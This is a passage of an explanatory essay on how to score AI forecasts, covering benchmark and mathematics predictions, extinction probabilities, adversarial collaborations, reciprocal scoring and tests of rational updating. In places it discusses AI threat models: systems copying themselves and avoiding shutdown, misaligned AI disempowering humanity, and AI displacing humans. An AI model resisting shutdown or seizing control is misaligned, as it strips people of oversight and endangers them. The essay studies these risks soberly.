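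Sceptics can be overconfident too. Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics, in July 2025, and reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If "likely" meant 60% and "pure fantasy" meant 1%, Schmidt gained 5.9 bits on Marcus. Marcus gains much less from safe predictions. If he was 99% sure that no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in 2025, he gained only 0.14 bits on someone who gave that 90%. He would need about 43 such successes to make up for the one failure.

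### Which claims people remember and who grades them

Taylor found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it, and that only the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Todd had forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

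These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two reviews used different kinds of forecast. Todd mostly used a panel's numerical estimates on fixed questions, and such estimates can err in either direction. Taylor collected notable statements, most of which said that AI would do something by a certain date. Such a statement can be wrong only by overestimating AI. If the event comes years early, the prediction still counts as correct, even though its author underestimated AI. For example, OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A grader would mark the 2026 prediction correct, although it greatly understated what happened.

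Taylor acknowledged that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Other lists deliberately select notable predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions, and by August only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. An audience that reviews only loud claims will underrate AI forecasters in general, just as one that reviews only disasters will overrate people who always predict them.

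The one forecast the Ledger graded a success was Yudkowsky's, about the Olympiad gold medal. He had said only that the chance was at least 16%, so the Ledger gave him credit for a firmer prediction than he had made. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger graded this a failure because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% from 2014 to 2023. That growth refutes his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether deep learning or radiologists were better at reading scans.

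Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take between six and 18. This fits Amodei's claim about code fairly well. But Todd chose the rule after seeing the results, and it allows a threefold delay. It would move the deadline for Musk's April 2024 prediction from the end of 2025 to the spring of 2029.

Self-grading is another source of bias. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct, while volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half true or weakly true. But Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their SWE-bench prediction more harshly than an outsider did. The State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict and never edits the original wording, so readers can at least find the generous grades.

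### A near miss

Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI solved none of them that year, and Taylor marked the forecast false. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

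McLau was about eight months late, but far closer than most experts. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

To compare the two views, suppose two forecasters predict the year in which an AI first solves a Millennium Prize problem. Forecaster E (early) gives 60% to 2025, 20% to 2026 and 10% to 2027, and spreads the last 10% evenly over the following ten years. Forecaster L (late) spreads the probability evenly over the sixty years from 2025 to 2084, which puts the median at the end of 2054. Lower figures are better in every row.

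| Score | E | L |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in 2025? Brier score | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Solved in 2025? Log penalty, bits | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| Year solved: log penalty, bits | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Year solved: ranked score, years | 0.4 | 18.5 |

L scores much better on the yes-or-no question about 2025, but E scores 3.6 bits better on the full question of when, because E gave 2026 twelve times as much probability as L did. The ranked score, which gives credit for being close, favours E even more strongly.

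The scores over dates partly support the familiar excuse of having been right but early, though only to the extent that a forecaster committed to later dates beforehand. McLau published one number, for one year and one family of models. If he had spread his remaining 40% evenly over the forty years after 2025, he would have given 2026 only 1%, and L would beat him by 0.7 bits on the log score. E's distribution is a more natural guess at what he believed, but it is still a guess, so McLau can't be credited with its score.

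Todd, by contrast, committed to a longer period and gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. That forecast loses 3.8 bits, nearly three times what McLau's 60% lost on the narrower question, but a list of hits and misses would probably include only McLau's miss.

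## Forecasts that have not resolved: AGI dates and human extinction

The two forecasts that people most want to judge are when AGI will arrive and whether AI will wipe out humanity. Neither has resolved. Published probabilities of catastrophe from AI range from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, humanity will almost certainly perish. A critical review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, puts the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI's goals match people's, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders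 warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Two projects collected numerical forecasts under more controlled conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the first, a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the second, a 2023 follow-up that paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics.

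| Forecaster | Event | Deadline or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Near certain |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | By about 2036 | Above 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 6% |
| Critical reviewer | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None stated | 2.6% |
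| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |

### What the numbers refer to

Almost all of these forecasts concern different events. In the 2023 project, "existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. One commenter on the results was as worried overall as the concerned group, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

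Hanson's forecasts show how much one person's estimate can depend on the definition of doom. In the foom debate he gave less than 1% to a sudden takeover by a single programmed AI, and people often quote this as his chance of doom. But a reader who has followed Hanson since recalls him giving about 30% to human extinction within a year of human-level AI. The two figures are compatible, because extinction could also come from AI built by large companies or governments, from war, or from competition among many AIs. Hanson also regards some futures in which AI replaces people as acceptable, while Yudkowsky would count them as doom.

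AGI has the same problem. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI".

Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how researchers ask the question. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. A critic replied that even a far weaker effect could change an estimate a thousandfold.

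Readers also cannot treat the experts' median as the view of their whole profession. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a major danger. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to giving such numbers at all, because journalists take a senior researcher's "10%" for an expert estimate when no field has a record of predicting extinction from AI. Gold is right that no such record exists, but readers still learn more about what Hubinger believes from a number than from "a serious risk". Forecasters can counter the false authority by explaining what the number is based on.

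### Why waiting does not settle it

People can score a forecast of extinction from AI only if humanity survives. Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and a rival says 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the rival scores 0.14 bits better than Hubinger. If it doesn't, Hubinger scores 3.3 bits better, but nobody will be left to record it. A forecaster who cares only about reputation should therefore say 0%, whatever the evidence. Even end-of-the-world bets, which pay the pessimist in advance, do not solve this problem.

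Survival so far is even weaker evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, which depends on a system that nobody has built. Suppose two people both gave a 2% chance that superintelligence would exist by now, but one thought it would be 99% likely to kill everyone and the other thought 1%. The first gave survival to date a probability of 98.02%, and the second gave it 99.98%. The difference is 0.03 bits, so an observer who initially trusted both equally should now favour the second by 1.02 to 1.

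If someone builds such a system and people are still alive well afterwards, the optimist gains 6.6 bits on the pessimist, and someone who had said 20% gains 6.3. A near-certain forecast is therefore falsifiable and risky, although someone could still argue that the system was not built "with present methods".

Rare events create a milder version of the problem even when people survive them. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. On average, 50 years pass before one arrives, and until then a forecaster who says 2% scores worse than one who says 0%, though by only 0.0004 a year under the Brier score. A 20-year career has a two-in-three chance of containing no pandemic, in which case the forecaster who said 0% would retire with a perfect score.

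When a pandemic comes, the 2% forecaster gains about 0.04 on the 0% forecaster under the Brier score, enough to offset the losses from 99 quiet years. Under the log score, the 0% forecaster's penalty is infinite. A long enough record therefore corrects the unfair ranking for pandemics, and probably for smaller AI disasters. It can't do so for extinction, because the first event would end the record.

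Sempere adds that any forecast people act on is harder to score. If a high estimate of danger persuades governments to take precautions and nothing happens, the forecast looks foolish. The organisers could ask for the probability of disaster if no precautions were taken, but then nobody could resolve the question.

### Evidence that should arrive by 2030

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concluded that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. Participants' accuracy on questions that have already resolved, the obvious proxy, showed no correlation with their views of long-run risk. It is more promising to look for questions on which the two camps expect different answers, and whose answers would change their minds.

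The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. Nine of its 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and proposed "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100, most of which would resolve by 2030.

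Neither side persuaded the other. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to politicians and the public paying attention after the release of GPT-4, rather than to a sceptic's argument. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. The larger tournament had ended the same way after four months of discussion, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

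One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow the gap between their forecasts by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Arithmetic explains much of this apparent stubbornness. Suppose a sceptic's forecast is 1%, and the sceptic thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. In the institute's illustration of a strong question, the sceptic moves to 3.4% if the sign appears and to 0.4% if it doesn't. A worried participant at 25% who thinks the sign is 60% likely should expect the sceptic to end up at 2.2% on average, because 0.6 × 3.37 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 2.19. The worried participant should expect no change on average in their own forecast, because it should already reflect any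 change they expect. So although the sceptic would more than triple their estimate if the sign appeared, the worried participant should expect the gap to close by only 1.2 points out of 24.

Different evidence would also sway the two camps. Worried participants would change their forecasts most in response to the progress of alignment research, and sceptics in response to lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities, which dominate most forecasting contests, turned out to be weak cruxes, so the next benchmark result will not settle the argument about extinction.

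The groups also agreed that very capable AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were more similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to at least one of a set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

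The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Worried participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that temperament contributes too. Most of the 2023 questions resolve in 2030, and the answers will show which group forecast the near future better. The institute leaves open how much that should count towards a forecast for 2100.

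### Scoring forecasters against each other

When a question won't resolve in time to score a forecast, other forecasters' predictions might serve as the benchmark. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with strong records into independent groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

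Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if the others know that at least one of the three always does the careful work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same figure, only the careful answer remains stable.

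Their more general model gives each forecaster two reasons to be accurate. If f is the forecast, θ the truth and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts, the forecaster tries to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + the cost of effort,

where α measures how much they care about the truth and π is set by the prize. The best forecast is an average of their estimate of θ and their estimate of f̄, weighted by α and π. If everyone's information is unbiased, both estimates equal what their own research tells them, so they report it honestly, and a larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

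The organisers tested the method on questions that would resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The organisers told one group that $100 prizes would go to the five people with the best Brier scores, a second group that the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random.

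| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Forecasters scored on predicting the panel's forecasts made central forecasts as accurate as those of forecasters scored on actual outcomes. Across the whole range, they were slightly less accurate, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups were clearly more accurate than people who were not rewarded for accuracy.

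This shows that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but not that it finds the truth about extinction, because diligent people will get closer to the right answer about oil prices in three weeks whatever they first believed. Suppose someone privately believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. They would earn most by saying 0.12% if the panel resembled the 2023 sceptics, and 20% if it resembled the worried group. Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters will adjust their answers towards the panel's views if they expect it to be biased, but reply that this is a poor strategy when the panel has a strong record. No panel has a record on extinction, and the two camps disagree about who should sit on one.

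Private knowledge is a lesser worry. If each member of a 50-person panel has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That calculation doesn't apply when only people at a few AI companies know the relevant facts.

In the 2022 tournament's version of the test, participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is mild evidence for the sceptics. It would be stronger if people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts were also good at predicting AI. Part of the effect may arise because people whose own views are near the middle of the group can more easily guess where the middle is.

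### Predictable changes of mind

A third substitute is to check whether a forecaster's probability drifts in a direction the forecaster could have foreseen, which requires neither an outcome nor a panel. A rational forecaster's probability shouldn't drift this way, because someone who expects to assign 60% next year has reason to assign 60% today. More generally, the expected value of tomorrow's probability should equal today's probability.

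Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They measure how much someone's mind has changed by adding up the squares of the changes, and they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, the two must balance on average:

expected sum of (p₍ₜ₊₁₎ − p₍ₜ₎)² = expected fall in p(1 − p).

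Uncertainty is zero once the answer is known, so the total expected movement equals the initial uncertainty. The paper's example is someone who watches two coin tosses and states the chance that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Stated chance of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails first (two cases) | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

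The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75. Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% without becoming surer builds up far more movement than that. Someone who starts at 50% and updates rationally has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. In a test of more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, movement was 20% greater than their growing certainty justified. On average, these forecasters changed their minds too much, unlike Tetlock's experts, who had changed theirs too little.

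A forecast can drift steadily in one direction and still be rational. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless there is a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the chance of winning is 12.5%. If no gaffe comes, it rises to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Each week, it was equally likely to fall to zero.

Extinction forecasts work the same way, except that nobody survives to see one come true. Someone who at the start of 2027 spreads a 20% chance of extinction evenly over the years to 2100 should lower it to 17.8% by the end of 2036 if humanity has survived and nothing else has changed. The 2.7% chance that humanity has died out by then, which would put the probability at 100%, balances this decline. Survivors will see only the decline in honest pessimists' forecasts, and may accuse those pessimists of having been predictably too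 gloomy.

Dates are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be quite normal for a rational person with certain beliefs. A forecaster who thinks AGI might take a century can honestly move their average date by decades in response to modest news. To judge the change, an observer needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was beforehand, which people who announce a new timeline seldom say.

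In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's speed in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

A single change of mind fails the test only if it is enormous. Suppose Patel's estimate of the chance of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 had gone from 20% to 60%. A rational person who starts at 20% will reach 60% at some point in at most one case out of three, so such a move is unremarkable. The fair criticism would be that Patel could have seen the results in mathematics coming and should have raised the estimate earlier. That depends on what Patel knew in the spring, and we can't tell that from the size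 of the change.

In a debate published on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and Patel disagree less than their headline dates suggest, because they named different events and Erdil gave a fast outcome a substantial probability. The test can't be applied to a single statement from each, but observers could start to apply it if both published a probability for the same event and deadline every few months.

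Christiano came closer to making his own updates testable. He had said beforehand that an Olympiad gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Since he gave the medal an 8% chance, four years without one should have lowered the 25% to 23.7%. His statement in September 2026 went much further. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Without a number, nobody can compare the size of this shift with the updates he had said evidence would cause.

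Announcements of such conversions also don't establish a trend, because someone whose estimate has hardly changed in a year doesn't publish an essay about it.

### Is 99% overconfident?

Since none of these methods can yet show which camp is more accurate, critics of near-certain doom mostly attack the structure of the argument. They say AI will kill everyone only if five things are all true: someone builds superintelligence, its goals conflict with ours, efforts to correct it fail, no warning prompts governments to act in time, and it is able to kill everyone. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the combined probability is 33%. For the combined probability to reach 99%, each would have to be about 99.8% likely.

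Yudkowsky and Soares take the first step as given because their forecast is conditional on it, and defenders of their view reverse the rest of the argument. They argue that survival requires everything to go right, while there are many separate ways to fail. If humanity faces five independent dangers, each with a 60% chance of being fatal, it has only about a 1% chance of surviving them all. According to the critical review, the book compares this to a person playing chess against the program Stockfish, where nobody can predict the winning moves but Stockfish will almost certainly win.

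Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on which outcome counts as the default. Both also tend to treat the items as more independent than they are, which pushes the total too far towards 0% or 100% when the items all depend on the same uncertain question. If AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of the five dangers is 90% likely to be fatal in the hard case and 5% likely in the easy case, the average danger is 47.5%. Five independent dangers of that size would kill everyone 96% of the time. The correct figure is 61%, because people would usually survive all five in the easy case.

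Doubt about the argument itself has the same effect. Someone who is 95% sure that the case for doom is sound, and thinks extinction is 99.9% likely if it is and 20% likely if it isn't, should put the overall probability at 95.9%. To reach 99%, they would have to be almost certain that the argument contains no mistake, on a subject where no one has had the chance to learn from errors. The same reasoning limits how low sceptics' forecasts can reasonably go. Someone who is 95% sure that the danger is imaginary, but thinks extinction is 20% likely if it is real, should put the overall probability at 1%, which is eight times the sceptical group's median.

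In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander accepts that the danger is serious but argues that doom is not certain. An AI able to kill everyone, he says, would have to invent superweapons on its own while people tried to stop it. AIs about as clever as the greatest human scientists should come first, and people should be able to get useful work out of them, either because those AIs have no goals of their own, because their goals fit the situations they trained for, or because people are still strong enough to make them cooperate.

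Alexander has been just as critical of the opposite mistake. In 2023 he named the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody can predict what AI will do, everything will be fine. Ignorance is as much a reason to move away from a forecast of 0.1% as from one of 99%, and it doesn't determine what the probability should be.

Historical comparisons don't settle the question either. Freitas-Groff (2023) looked at cases people cite as precedents for superhuman AI, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how one combines them, these cases give a starting probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Most of them don't support a probability above 50%, so someone who forecasts 99%, or one in a million, needs further arguments to justify it.

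In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) thinks a single probability is the wrong tool because it merges evidence with ignorance. He imagines a die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four might. Someone asked for the probability of a star might say one in three, which conceals how much they don't know. Lohn would have experts divide 100% between certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who says 25% might mean 25%, 75% and 0% respectively, or 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%.

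Those are very different states of knowledge, and asking for all three numbers would probably resolve some of the disagreement between people at 5% and people at 30%. It would help less with the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who say they are not ignorant about how this ends. But neither the Brier score nor the log score can be used on a forecast that leaves most of its weight on "don't know".

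### Whether the number changes a decision

Many people in the debate think the exact figure does not matter in practice. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying and a 25% chance call for the same policy, since both are "too damn high". The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be. He reasoned that if mathematicians could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That estimate is the same whether the risk starts at 2% or 90%, because it depends on the size of the reduction.

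The opposing answer is that some choices do depend on how high the risk is. If halting AI development for good would remove the danger but reduce the value of a future in which AI goes well by 30%, halting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 30%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should then vote the same way as someone at 1%, and differently from someone at 99%. A precaution that halves the risk but reduces that value by 0.5% is worthwhile if the risk is above 1%, so people at 20% and 99% should support it and the sceptical group, at 0.12%, should oppose it.

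The policies people recommend follow this pattern. The critical review describes Yudkowsky and Soares's position as "ban or bust" and supports the view of the philosopher Will MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover somewhere between 1% and 40% and wants to pursue every measure that helps a little, including ways to slow AI development. Such measures are a distraction if doom is nearly certain without a ban, but otherwise they may be most of what can be achieved.

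A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* suggests that the disagreement over whether the risk is "extremely high" or "medium-sized" matters mostly because it reveals different background models of AI. This fits the choice between a ban and safety research, because MacAskill expects research to lower the risk appreciably, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to achieve almost nothing in the time available. A government choosing between the two measures needs to know how much each would reduce the risk, and it can't work that out from a probability of doom alone, whether 20% or 99%.
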